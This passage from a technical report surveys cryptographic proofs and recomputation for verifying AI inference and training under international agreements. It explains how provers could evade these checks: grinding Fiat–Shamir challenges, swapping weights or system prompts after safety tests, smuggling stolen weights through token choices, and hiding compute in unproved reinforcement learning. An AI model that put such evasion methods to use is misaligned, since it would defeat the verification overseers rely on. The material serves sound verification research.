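x(u, v) = 4 − 3u − v + 2uv

For example, w(1, 1) = 5, the last weight. The claim is now that w × x, added up over the four positions, equals 24. With p = 101, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The prover adds up the terms over v only and sends the result, g(u) = 11 + 9u − 7u². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 11 + 13 = 24.
2. The verifier picks a random value for u, such as 3. Since g(3) = −25, which is 76 modulo 101, the prover now has to show that w(3, v) × x(3, v) adds up to 76 over v = 0 and v = 1.
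3. The prover sends h(v) = −25 − 15v + 40v². The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −25 + 0, which is 76 again.
4. The verifier picks a random value for v, such as 2. Since h(2) = 105, which is 4 modulo 101, the only claim left is that w(3, 2) × x(3, 2) = 4.
5. The two values are 21 and 5. Their product is 105, or 4 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

A prover that claims the sum is 25 must send a false polynomial in step 1, because the true one adds up to 24. The false and true polynomials agree for at most two of the 101 possible values of u. Unless the verifier happens to pick one of those, the prover must defend another false claim in the next round. The prover's chance of success over both rounds is at most 4 in 101.

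Real systems use much larger fields. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a proof system for language models in which the verifier draws random numbers from a field of about 2^124 elements. Each extra round doubles the number of terms the method can handle, so a sum of 32,768 terms takes 15 rounds, and a false sum would pass with probability about 2^−119. To check a whole matrix product, the verifier first uses random numbers to combine all the product's entries into a single sum.

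The verifier still needs the two values in step 5. The prover supplies w(3, 2) using a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of a committed polynomial at any point. The value x(3, 2) depends on the outputs of the previous layer, which are this layer's inputs, so the prover justifies it with another sumcheck. The proof continues backwards from the reply, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows.

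In a plain sumcheck, each revealed value, such as w(3, 2) = 21, is an equation in the secret weights, so a verifier that collected enough of them could solve for the weights. A zero-knowledge version hides these values with random masks. Sable does not mask them, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights completely.

In practice, the two sides do not have to exchange messages. The prover can replace the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything it has sent so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. Anyone can check the finished proof at any later time.

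### Proving other functions with tables

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions that are not simple sums, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. For each of these functions, a public table lists every allowed input with its correct output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table.

Sable does this with a technique called LogUp. A random coefficient first combines each pair of input and output into a single number. Suppose the table then contains 7, 12 and 20, and the prover used 12, 20 and 12 again. The prover states that it used the entries 0, 2 and 1 times, and the verifier picks a random X to test whether

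1/(X − 12) + 1/(X − 20) + 1/(X − 12) = 0/(X − 7) + 2/(X − 12) + 1/(X − 20).

If the prover had used a false pair with the number 13, the left side would contain 1/(X − 13). No fraction on the right could match it, so the two sides would differ for almost every X. A method closely related to sumcheck proves that the prover added up the fractions correctly.

The wrap-around in a finite field creates loopholes. Modulo 101, a sum of 24 is the same as a sum of 125, so the prover could substitute one for the other. It must therefore also prove that every number stayed in a range too small to wrap around. The prover could also hide a false lookup by repeating it 101 times, because the copies add up to 101/(X − 13), which is zero modulo 101. Sable's proof for a text of 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups, far more than its prime of about 2.1 billion. Solberg therefore divides the lookups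 into 103 groups, each too small to hide a false lookup this way.

### The proof describes an integer version of the model

AI chips normally run models with floating-point numbers, so results can vary slightly with rounding, as they do in training. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so most systems prove the calculation for an integer version of the model, with fixed rules for every rounding step.

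That version behaves a little differently from the original. Solberg tested both versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that they gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. Test scores changed much less. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%.

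Coarser rounding can do far more damage. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, report that a small model produced nonsense when their software stored the values passing between its layers in 12 bits. At about 24 bits it worked again and agreed with the original on about 85% of next tokens.

An agreement would therefore have to treat the integer version as the approved model, and both the safety tests and the public would have to use it. A state that served the floating-point model could not prove its answers afterwards, because many of the tokens would differ from the integer version's. Lim and Yong also warn that a proof about the integer version is no evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. The integer version need not be slow, though. Solberg's software generated text as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version when serving one user, and 79% as fast when serving 32 at once.

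### Progress since 2024

zkLLM, an early system for large language models, appeared in 2024. By Solberg's account, it took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In 2025, zkGPT needed about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *NANOZK* gives each layer of a model its own proof of constant size.

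In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier systems covered only part of the task. They say zkGPT demonstrated a partial proof for a single token, and zkLLM concentrated on components such as softmax. DeepProve covers every token of a reply. It can prove 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and the verifier needs 1 to 3.7 seconds. Sharing the work among several machines raised the speed to up to 1,855 tokens a minute.

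Three systems from autumn 2026 handle much larger models, but they prove different things.

| System | Largest model tested | Time to prove | Hides the weights | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 220 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | Yes | One token per request by default |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B, 32 billion parameters | 122 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | The whole reply |
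| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 1,259 seconds for one run | No | 5 of the run's 163 parts |

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve as an open-source prototype on 2 November 2026. The company developed it with researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and StarkWare, which makes cryptographic proof systems. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The prover's work grows with the number of parameters used for each token, although the commitment covers all 400 billion.

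The prover first takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment is enough for roughly 16 million requests. After the model has answered requests, the prover proves them in batches. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a batch of 24 requests runs at about 110 tokens per second on one H100, while a single request runs at only 17. The weights do not fit in the chip's memory, so they stream in from about 290 GB of ordinary memory. Each proof is 18.78 MB, and a verifier without an AI chip can check it in about 17 seconds.

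Pogorelec reports that proving an answer takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. FlashProve relies on hash functions, so no practical quantum attack on it is known.

The developers wrote proofs of the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge property in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference for the fast one, and the two agreed on every test proof. However, Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the protocol's proofs has also not been formally checked. A bug in that program could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, because soundness holds whatever software the prover runs. But it could leak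 information about the weights, so a state would want to audit the program before using it on a secret model.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the text that a proof processes. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, explains that a proof checks only one token by default. The proof shows that this token is the model's most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. A batch of 24 requests therefore yields 24 checked tokens in about 220 seconds, or one every nine seconds. Checking each token of a 500-token reply in this way would take one H100 about 77 minutes.

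FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the most likely one. Neither setting checks sampling, the weighted random draw by which models often choose the next token. A prover could therefore choose its "random" tokens to suit itself. It could also cut a reply short and pass it off as complete. The limit of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, rules out most long documents and conversations.

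The default setting could still support an audit if the state always used the most likely token. The prover would commit to its replies, and the verifier would then choose random positions and ask for proofs of those tokens. If a secretly substituted model would have chosen a different token at 10% of positions, each proof would have a 10% chance of exposing the swap, and 29 proofs together would have a 95% chance. They would take about four and a half minutes on one H100 if the prover could keep its batches full.

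A substitute that behaved differently only on rare prompts would be much harder to detect. If one reply in 1,000 came from the other model, the verifier would need about 30,000 random checks to have the same chance of detecting it.

### Two alternatives to FlashProve

Sable, a system from MoonMath.ai, proves a whole reply exactly. Its proof covers every token, where the reply stops, and the random draw, which depends on a number the verifier supplies. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B and 398 seconds to prove 16,384. That is 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's software takes to run the model on the same tokens, most of which the software reads together as a prompt instead of generating one by one. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because it ran on a faster chip.

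The main obstacle for rival states is that Sable does not hide the weights. Solberg intends it for open models and for auditors who can handle proofs of 106 to 477 MiB. A second, zero-knowledge proof wrapped around the first would hide the weights and make the proof smaller, but Solberg has built only parts of that layer. If the number of questions were strictly limited, a verifier might not collect enough proofs to recover the weights, but even a few would reveal something about them.

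*Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by proving only part of each run. The prover divides the run into parts, commits to the values that pass between them, and then proves a random selection, always along with the part that reads the prompt and the part that produces the answer. On a small model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving 7 of 47 parts took 22% as long as proving all of them.

For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, Lim and Yong divided the run into 163 parts and proved the two end parts plus three of the other 161. If one of those 161 was false, the chance of selecting it was 3 in 161, or about 1.9%. If a cheater falsified one part each time, it would take 160 separate audits to reach a 95% chance of detection. If the cheater had to falsify eight parts, selecting 20 would detect the cheating with a probability of about 66%.

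The Fiat–Shamir transform is dangerous in this design because it uses a hash of the prover's own commitments to decide which parts to prove. The prover can change a false value slightly, see which parts the new hash selects, and repeat until the selection misses every false part. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that the verifier supply a random number after the prover has registered its commitments. A state would have to fix two other weaknesses before relying on the prototype. The developers generated its secret setup values themselves for testing, and anyone who knows those values might be able to forge proofs. The commitments also rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break.

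### Running a sample of answers again

In recomputation, which needs no proof, the prover records each prompt, reply and random seed and commits to the records. The verifier then draws a random sample, and a machine with the committed weights reruns the model on it. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a second route to provable inference, alongside zero-knowledge proofs.

Rerunning answers takes far fewer chips than proving them. Suppose a state uses 10,000 chips to answer the public. Proving every answer, at 72 times the computation needed to produce it, would take another 720,000 chips, and proving one in 1,000 would take 720. Rerunning one in 1,000 would take about 10. But the machine that reruns answers needs a copy of the weights, so it has to stay in the prover's building and release only a pass or fail, as in Cankaya's design.

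The machine can check the reply without regenerating it. It gives the model the prompt and the recorded reply, then uses the recorded seed to check which token the model would have chosen at each position. A mismatch at one position does not affect the next, and processing the whole reply at once is faster than generating it token by token.

Honest runs can differ because of rounding. If the two leading tokens have scores of 7.031 and 7.030, a rounding difference of 0.002 can change which one comes first. But if the prover's token has a score of 3.2, rounding cannot explain the choice. The verifier must therefore decide whether rounding could account for the pattern of differences.

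Providers often compress a model to 8-bit numbers to serve it more cheaply. In Solberg's measurements, one such version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the 16-bit original at 4.5% of positions. Suppose honest runs on two types of chip disagree at 1% of positions (an invented figure), and the verifier raises an alarm if it finds 25 or more mismatches in 1,000 tokens.

| Model the prover ran | Expected mismatches | Chance of a wrong verdict |
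|---|---|---|
| The declared 16-bit model | 10 | 1 in 24,000 (false alarm) |
| The 8-bit version | 45 | 1 in 2,800 (missed swap) |

These odds assume that mismatches occur independently. Smaller changes are also much harder to detect. If further training raised the mismatch rate only from 1% to 1.2%, the verifier would need about 140,000 tokens for the same error rates. Removing a model's safeguards might change its answers to ordinary questions just as little, so the verifier would do better to include prompts where the safeguards matter.

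The verifier can also compare activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. In TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the prover records hashes of features of these numbers. As Solberg explains, a verifier that has the model can use these hashes to check approximately whether the claimed computation took place. Activations contain more information than tokens do, because a different model can choose the same word after a different calculation.

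### Catching stolen weights in the answers

Recomputation can also expose theft of a model's weights. An attacker who has taken over a server could hide the weights in the model's replies. Wherever two tokens are about equally plausible, the attacker could choose one to encode a 0 and the other to encode a 1. At one bit per token, sending out the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take 6.5 trillion tokens of ordinary-looking text.

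A fixed seed removes most of this freedom, because an honest server then has only one correct token at nearly every position. The thief can use a different token only as often as rounding would explain. If that is 10 times in 1,000 tokens, and the thief switches to the second-best token each time, the choice of positions can encode at most about 78 bits. The theft would then need about 13 times as much text. Razzaq lists detecting tampered servers among the uses that Anthropic proposes for its proofs, but a proof that ignores sampling would leave this channel open.

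### A lighter test that follows one path

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a test that falls between a full proof and recomputation. The prover runs the model and commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks one random number from the final layer. The prover opens that number, the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them. The verifier checks the arithmetic, then picks one of those earlier numbers at random. The two repeat this process layer by layer until they reach the prompt.

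The verifier follows a whole path because checking isolated numbers works badly. In the experiments, two models often differed noticeably only in their later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually miss the difference. Following a path also ties the answer to the prompt, which the prover cannot change.

The prover needs only milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. Anchuri and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and it detected every swap between models with very different behaviour. They also tried to forge activations that would lead from the real prompt to a false answer. Several natural strategies failed, including one that adjusted the activations step by step to reduce the errors.

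This evidence is weaker than a proof of soundness. The formal argument covers only a prover that swaps in a model with substantially different behaviour, so it may not cover a slightly retrained copy of an approved model. The forgery experiments show that certain attacks fail, but a state could spend years looking for one that works. Each check also reveals some activations and weights, so the method is not zero-knowledge. Anchuri and colleagues see it as best suited to repeated audits and to provers that would be penalised if caught (covert adversaries).

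### Safe models and hidden models

A verified answer shows that certain weights produced it, not that the model is safe. Those weights could have a dangerous flaw that the safety tests missed. Lim and Yong note that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name", and a safety approval is worthless if it applies to other weights. The prover therefore has to make its commitment before the tests, then prove both its test answers and its later answers to the public against that commitment.

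The verifier also needs to know the full prompt. Developers usually place their own instructions before a user's question, and the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. If an agreement doesn't cover those instructions, a state could pass the tests with instructions that make the model cautious, then replace them later without changing the weights.

A verified answer also cannot rule out that another model is running on other chips. Lim and Yong note that even a complete proof does not show how much physical computation took place. Lui advises against putting all or most technical and political effort into checking inference, and describes such checks as working alongside measures to account for undeclared computation.

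## Can training be proved without showing the record?

A verifier that repeats part of a training run receives a checkpoint of the model and some of the training data. If the prover supplied a zero-knowledge proof instead, the verifier would learn only whether the training followed the declared procedure. FlashProve already produces zero-knowledge proofs of inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Training is harder to prove because it takes more computation per token and consists of many steps that depend on one another.

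### From one answer to one training step

Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and makes predictions by multiplying its input by that weight. For the input 3 it predicts 6, but the correct answer in the training data is 5. The error is 1, and the correction for the weight is the error times the input, or 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

A proof of inference would cover only the forward pass, 2 × 3 = 6. A proof of training also has to cover the backward pass, which calculates the correction of 3, and the update, which produces the new weight of 1.7.

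In a large model, each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other computes the corrections for the weights. The proof therefore covers about three times as much matrix arithmetic as a proof of inference on the same text. Many developers use an update rule called AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight. The prover has to commit to these averages too, because the next update depends on them.

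To prove a whole training run, the prover has to link its steps. Each step's proof includes commitments to the weights before and after the step, and the verifier checks that each step starts from the weights the previous one ended with. The prover can also merge two proofs into one through recursion, by proving that a verifier would accept both. Merging in pairs reduces 10,000 proofs to one in 14 rounds.

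### Three statements under one name

Researchers use the term "proof of training" for three different statements.

| What the proof shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Every step followed the declared procedure | Where the starting model came from, and whether other runs took place |
| Randomly chosen steps followed the declared procedure | Whether a few of the other steps were false |
| The finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the verifier chose | Nearly everything about how the developer trained it |

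### Proving every step

The first systems proved every step, but only for small models. In 2023 Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) with about 1,000 parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT*, this proof takes ten minutes, after about an hour of preparing commitments. Kaizen, a 2024 system for deep neural networks, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters.

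*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published as *VeriLoRA* (2026), extended proofs of training to language models by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which takes less computation than full training. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a weight matrix. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

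Liao and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on one A100 chip. Proving one training step took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Each step used a single text and trained only one pair of thin matrices per layer. If every step needed new commitments, 10,000 steps would take about three months on the same chip with the slowest model. The verifier takes less than four seconds per step but must check each one separately.

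Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, merge the proofs of individual training steps into one. They report 16.8 seconds per step for thin matrices of width 8 and 31.2 seconds for width 16. Merging 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four chips. A laptop can check the final proof of about 4 MB in a fifth of a second.

Their system can also prove that a run stayed within limits on its data, such as at most 5% medical texts, without revealing which texts it used. An agreement could limit biological data in the same way. But the prover labels the texts and the proof only counts the labels, so a state could hide a pathogen sequence by labeling it as general text.

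These results call for caution. Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model or its size, so nobody can compare their timings with VeriLoRA's. They give figures for an epoch of 10,000 steps, but one pass through their largest training set, 200,000 examples in batches of 64, would take only about 3,100. Their proof also accepts any update within a set error of the exact one, much as proof-of-learning does. They argue that the limit on each step prevents abuse, but a prover could push the weights slightly in the same direction at every step, and over thousands of steps these small errors could add up to a large one.

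Both systems start from an existing model, so they suit a rule that lets states adapt an approved model but not retrain it freely. They are much less useful for a limit on total compute, because most of the compute usually goes into training the original model.

### Proving a score instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* (zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models) proves a finished model's score on test texts, but does not prove any training steps. The verifier first chooses a measure, such as the model's loss. The prover then commits to the finished weights before the verifier chooses the test texts, so the prover cannot adjust the weights to suit the texts. Finally, the prover runs the model on the texts and proves the resulting score.

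Because the proof leaves out the backward pass and the updates, the computation needed does not depend on the length of the training run. The estimated proving time for a text of 512 tokens is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The developers got these estimates by measuring the main types of operation on artificial numbers and adding up the results. They did not time a complete proof on a real model.

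A score is weak evidence of how the training went. Two models can reach the same loss even if one was trained with ten times as much compute, for example because its developer had worse data. The proof also does not show which texts the model learned from or whether the developer used reinforcement learning.

The score can still give clues about a model's training. In an earlier experiment that *zkLLMPoT* cites, extra training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A low loss could therefore help a company show that it had trained a model on medicine. Under an arms agreement, the prover would more often want to show that it had not trained a model on something. A high loss is poor evidence of that, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a subject. The scheme is better suited to agreements that limit the test score itself.

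*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes another proof about the result of training, which shows that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only by a small, sparse or low-rank update. A low-rank update is one that can be written as a product of thin matrices, as in LoRA. An agreement could exempt such updates from new safety tests, but it would need to limit the permitted change carefully, because a low-rank update can still remove a model's safeguards.

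### A design for a whole pre-training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking pre-training by proving randomly chosen steps. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Their design covers only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights.

Before training, the prover writes a specification that lists every operation in a training step, including the matrix sizes, the order of additions, the update rule and the seed that determines the order of the data. It then publishes a single hash covering the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. Unlike zkLLMPoT, this design keeps the architecture secret, except for the number of layers and the model's approximate size, which the verifier can infer.

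The verifier then picks random documents from the committed dataset. The prover runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This first test shows that the specification describes a program the prover can run.

During training, the prover hashes six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, that makes 756 hashes covering about 35 GB of data per step. The prover publishes the hashes in a chain, so it cannot change an earlier step without changing everything after it.

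A device owned by the verifier independently hashes the traffic between the prover's servers, and the prover's record has to match those hashes. A cheaper version uses network cards that sign their own measurements, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider it weaker against an attacker who can tamper with the cards' software or supply chain.

The verifier also commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the chain is complete. The seed determines which steps the prover has to prove.

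### Answering a challenge

Suppose one server calculates a layer's output and sends it to the next server, and the verifier challenges one number in that output. The prover loads the saved weights, repeats the step on its own chips and proves four things:

1. The inputs and weights behind the number match the hashes published during training.
2. Multiplying and adding them, with the rounding that the chip uses, gives the number.
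3. The number matches the published hash of the layer's output.
4. The same number appears in the right place in the message that the verifier's device hashed.

The prover runs these checks inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that proves it ran another program correctly. The verifier sees the hashes and the proof but none of the numbers.

The second check is the main difference from earlier systems, which prove an integer version of the model. An integer version of a training run would end with different weights from the original run, because small rounding differences grow from step to step.

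Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead prove that the chip's own floating-point arithmetic was done correctly. A chip stores 12 as 1.5 × 2³ and 5 as 1.25 × 2². To multiply them, it multiplies 1.5 by 1.25 and adds the exponents, which gives 1.875 × 2⁵, or 60. The proof treats each part as a whole number and checks the multiplication, the addition and any rounding. This takes about 90 simple equations for each multiplication and addition.

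Checking every operation this way would be far too slow, and the usual shortcut, sumcheck, fails because the order of floating-point additions affects the result. The design therefore checks a random sample of the numbers in each matrix product. If 1% of those numbers are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 10^−20 chance of missing every error.

### A running limit on compute

The prover can also commit to a compute limit before training. Each step's proof then includes a running total:

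F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t) ≤ F_max.

Here F(t) is the total FLOP after step t, f(t) is the FLOP that the specification implies for that step, and F_max is the limit. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per step, the prover could complete a million steps, but no valid proof would exist for the next one.

A prover could try to stay below the limit by declaring a smaller run than the one it carried out. Each way of doing this leaves a different trace:

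- If the model is wider than declared, its committed weights do not fit the dimensions in the specification.
- If the prover trained on twice the declared data, half of the inputs are missing from the committed dataset. Opening seven random inputs would reveal this with a probability of 99%.
- If the prover carried out extra steps, the network device recorded more exchanges between servers than the chain has steps.

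The same method could limit how much of the data a public classifier flags as dangerous. The prover would no longer choose the labels, but it could run the classifier on its data beforehand and reword whatever was flagged.

### What sampling can miss

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write in their main text that a developer could exceed the limit only by breaking the proof system. In their appendix, they more cautiously describe the guarantee as "detection-grade", because the verifier checks only some of the steps. Checking 1,000 steps would almost certainly expose a run in which 1% of the steps were false, but would have only a 0.1% chance of finding a single false step in a million.

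A state might need to fake only one step of training. It could train a model in secret on undeclared chips, then replace the weights of its declared run with the secret ones between two steps. Every later step would be genuine. The network device might record the new weights as they passed between servers, but only as hashes, so the verifier could detect the swap only if it happened to challenge that step. The final model would reflect the secret run's banned data and undeclared compute.

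One defence would be to prove after every step that the weights had moved no further than training normally moves them, using a proof like the one Shang and Chen describe. A state would then have to spread the replacement over many steps, which would make the replacement easier to catch. Another defence is to prove every step and merge the proofs, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as a possible upgrade but do not consider ready.

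Storage also limits which steps the verifier can challenge. Keeping the weights from every step of a million-step run of Llama 3.1 405B would fill 810,000 one-terabyte drives. The prover could keep occasional checkpoints and repeat the training from the last one before the challenged step, or the verifier could audit each short stretch before the prover deletes it.

Honest runs would fail some checks too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect hardware faults to silently corrupt a run of this size about 100 to 1,000 times, and they know of no reliable way to tell such faults from cheating.

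### How firm the estimates are

Nobody has built this design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add about 2–10% to the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1 405B's, and they expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029.

Most of the overhead comes from the deterministic kernels that make the chips' results repeatable. The team tested these kernels only on a much smaller model. The slowdown rose from 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for texts of 8,192, so the overhead would probably be higher for longer texts. The team estimates that hashing would add 0.5–1.5%, assuming a better program than its current design, which would add 1.6–3.3%.

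The biggest risk is the backward pass. Kaizen and VeriLoRA prove it in integer arithmetic, but nobody has proved it for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. The team will start with a model of only a million parameters and acknowledges that a fundamental obstacle there would mean redesigning the protocol. Each type of chip also needs its own set of equations, so a state that trains on its own chips would have to disclose exactly how they add and round.

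### Which gaps matter most for the models of 2026

The design does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or traffic between chips inside a server.

The gap inside servers is tolerable when servers are small. A server with eight H100s at half their peak speed would need about eight years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a state could hardly hide a large run in one. But Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks connect 72 chips in the same way, each more than twice as fast as an H100. One rack could do the same work in less than six months without sending any data past the verifier's device.

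An agreement could require each declared run to stay in one data centre. If a run used several, the verifier would need a device on every link between them, including links that other companies or countries control.

The lack of support for mixture-of-experts models is more serious, because it excludes many leading models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. The specification has to list every operation in advance, but these models select which weights to use for each token as they run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the prover also commit to these selections at every step and prove that they are correct. They regard this as an extension of the design but have not worked out how much overhead it would add.

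Reinforcement learning leaves the largest gap for a state that wants to evade an agreement. The state could prove that its pre-training stayed within the limit, then continue with reinforcement learning that no proof covers. To close this gap, it would have to prove that the model produced the texts it learned from and that each text received the correct reward. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule or test can determine the reward. Models that learn by using websites or other outside software would be harder to cover, because the state may be unable to reproduce the responses they received. It would have to record those responses during training, and the verifier would need evidence that the record was genuine.

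## What do these proofs cost for the largest models?

Llama 3.1 405B's training run processed 15.6 trillion tokens, so proving it would take an enormous amount of computation even if each token needed only a little. How much of such a run a state could prove depends on why proving is slow and how much improved methods can speed it up.

### Why proving is slow

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang give four reasons why a proof takes far longer than the computation it covers.

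AI chips are fast because they have circuits that multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proofs use elements of a finite field, which are about 256 bits wide in systems based on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits wide in some newer ones. A 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller integer operations, and until recently proof software didn't use the chips' fast matrix circuits.

The prover also has to account for every number that passes between the model's layers, and these intermediate values can outnumber the weights. In Solberg's system, a text of 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion of them, or nearly 20 for each of the model's 32 billion weights. A proof of training has to cover the corrections for the weights as well.

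The prover then has to commit to all these values. Committing to 2^28 numbers (about 270 million) and proving a statement about them took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

Finally, the data for a proof rarely fits in a chip's memory. Proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 2.9 TB in total. An 80 GB chip can produce the proof only because the software handles one layer at a time, and moving data in and out takes time.

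### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues timed six proof systems and found that no single cost dominates. In VeriLoRA, the system for LoRA fine-tuning, the largest cost for short texts was opening commitments, which means proving that the values in the calculation match the committed ones. The researchers measured how this changed with the length of the text for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
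|---|---|---|
| Opening the fixed weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening the intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Whole proof | 38 s | 253 s |

The weights do not change with the text, so their share of the proving time shrinks as the text gets longer. In zkLLM, when the text doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, recalculating the intermediate values became the largest part of the proving time, at 44%. In a third system, sumcheck took 80–85% of the proving time.

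Memory ran out before data transfers became a serious delay. Transfers took at most 8% of the proving time where the researchers could measure them, but proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model required more memory than a 40 GB chip has. On an 80 GB chip, the proof took 327 seconds. DeepProve needed 260 GB of ordinary memory to prove 1,024 tokens of a model with only 270 million parameters.

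The researchers also tested the seven basic operations, or kernels, that make up the proofs. Memory speed limits some of them, such as the encoding step in hash-based commitments. Table lookups use very little of the available memory bandwidth, because parallel threads spend much of their time waiting for one another. Faster memory would therefore speed up some proofs much more than others.

### Proving time across systems

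The table shows each system's proving time divided by the number of tokens and parameters. The figures for Sable and FlashProve come from Solberg and the rest from Xia and colleagues, who include a result that the company Attestable published on its blog. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
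| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 0.68 | 5,500 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server processor | 0.70 | 2,600 |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | A100 | 0.39 | 30 |
| zkLLMPoT (estimate) | 13 billion | A100 | 0.26 | 20 |
| VeriLoRA (fine-tuning step) | 13 billion | A100 | 0.16 | 12 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 | 0.71 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 0.019 | 0.61 |
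| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | H100 | 0.009 | 0.56 |

The last column fell by a factor of about 50 between zkLLM in 2024 and FlashProve in 2026, but part of that gain comes from newer chips. Other differences make a strict ranking impossible:

- zkLLM calculates with numbers of about 256 bits, FlashProve with 64 bits and Sable with 31. Each system also rounds the model differently.
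- FlashProve's proofs hide the weights but check only one token per text by default, while Sable's cover whole replies without hiding the weights.
- Short texts look expensive because they share the fixed costs among fewer tokens. Very long ones are expensive because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.
- Counting all of Maverick's 400 billion parameters would reduce FlashProve's figure to 0.02.

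Proving times can vary widely even for the same system. When Xia and colleagues ran the public version of zkLLM on a slower type of A100, their timings implied a proving time of about 25 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. This is almost twice as long as zkLLM's developers reported for a model nearly twice the size.

### An estimate for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The following estimate uses Llama 3.1 405B's parameter and token counts and assumes a million training steps of about 15.6 million tokens each. Training takes about 21 million chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed, which costs $43 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume.

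**Proving every step.** Suppose the developer trains in integer arithmetic, and the prover matches FlashProve's speed of 0.56 picoseconds per parameter and token. A training step has about three times as much matrix arithmetic as inference, so the proofs take

3 × (0.56 × 10^−12) × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^13 seconds

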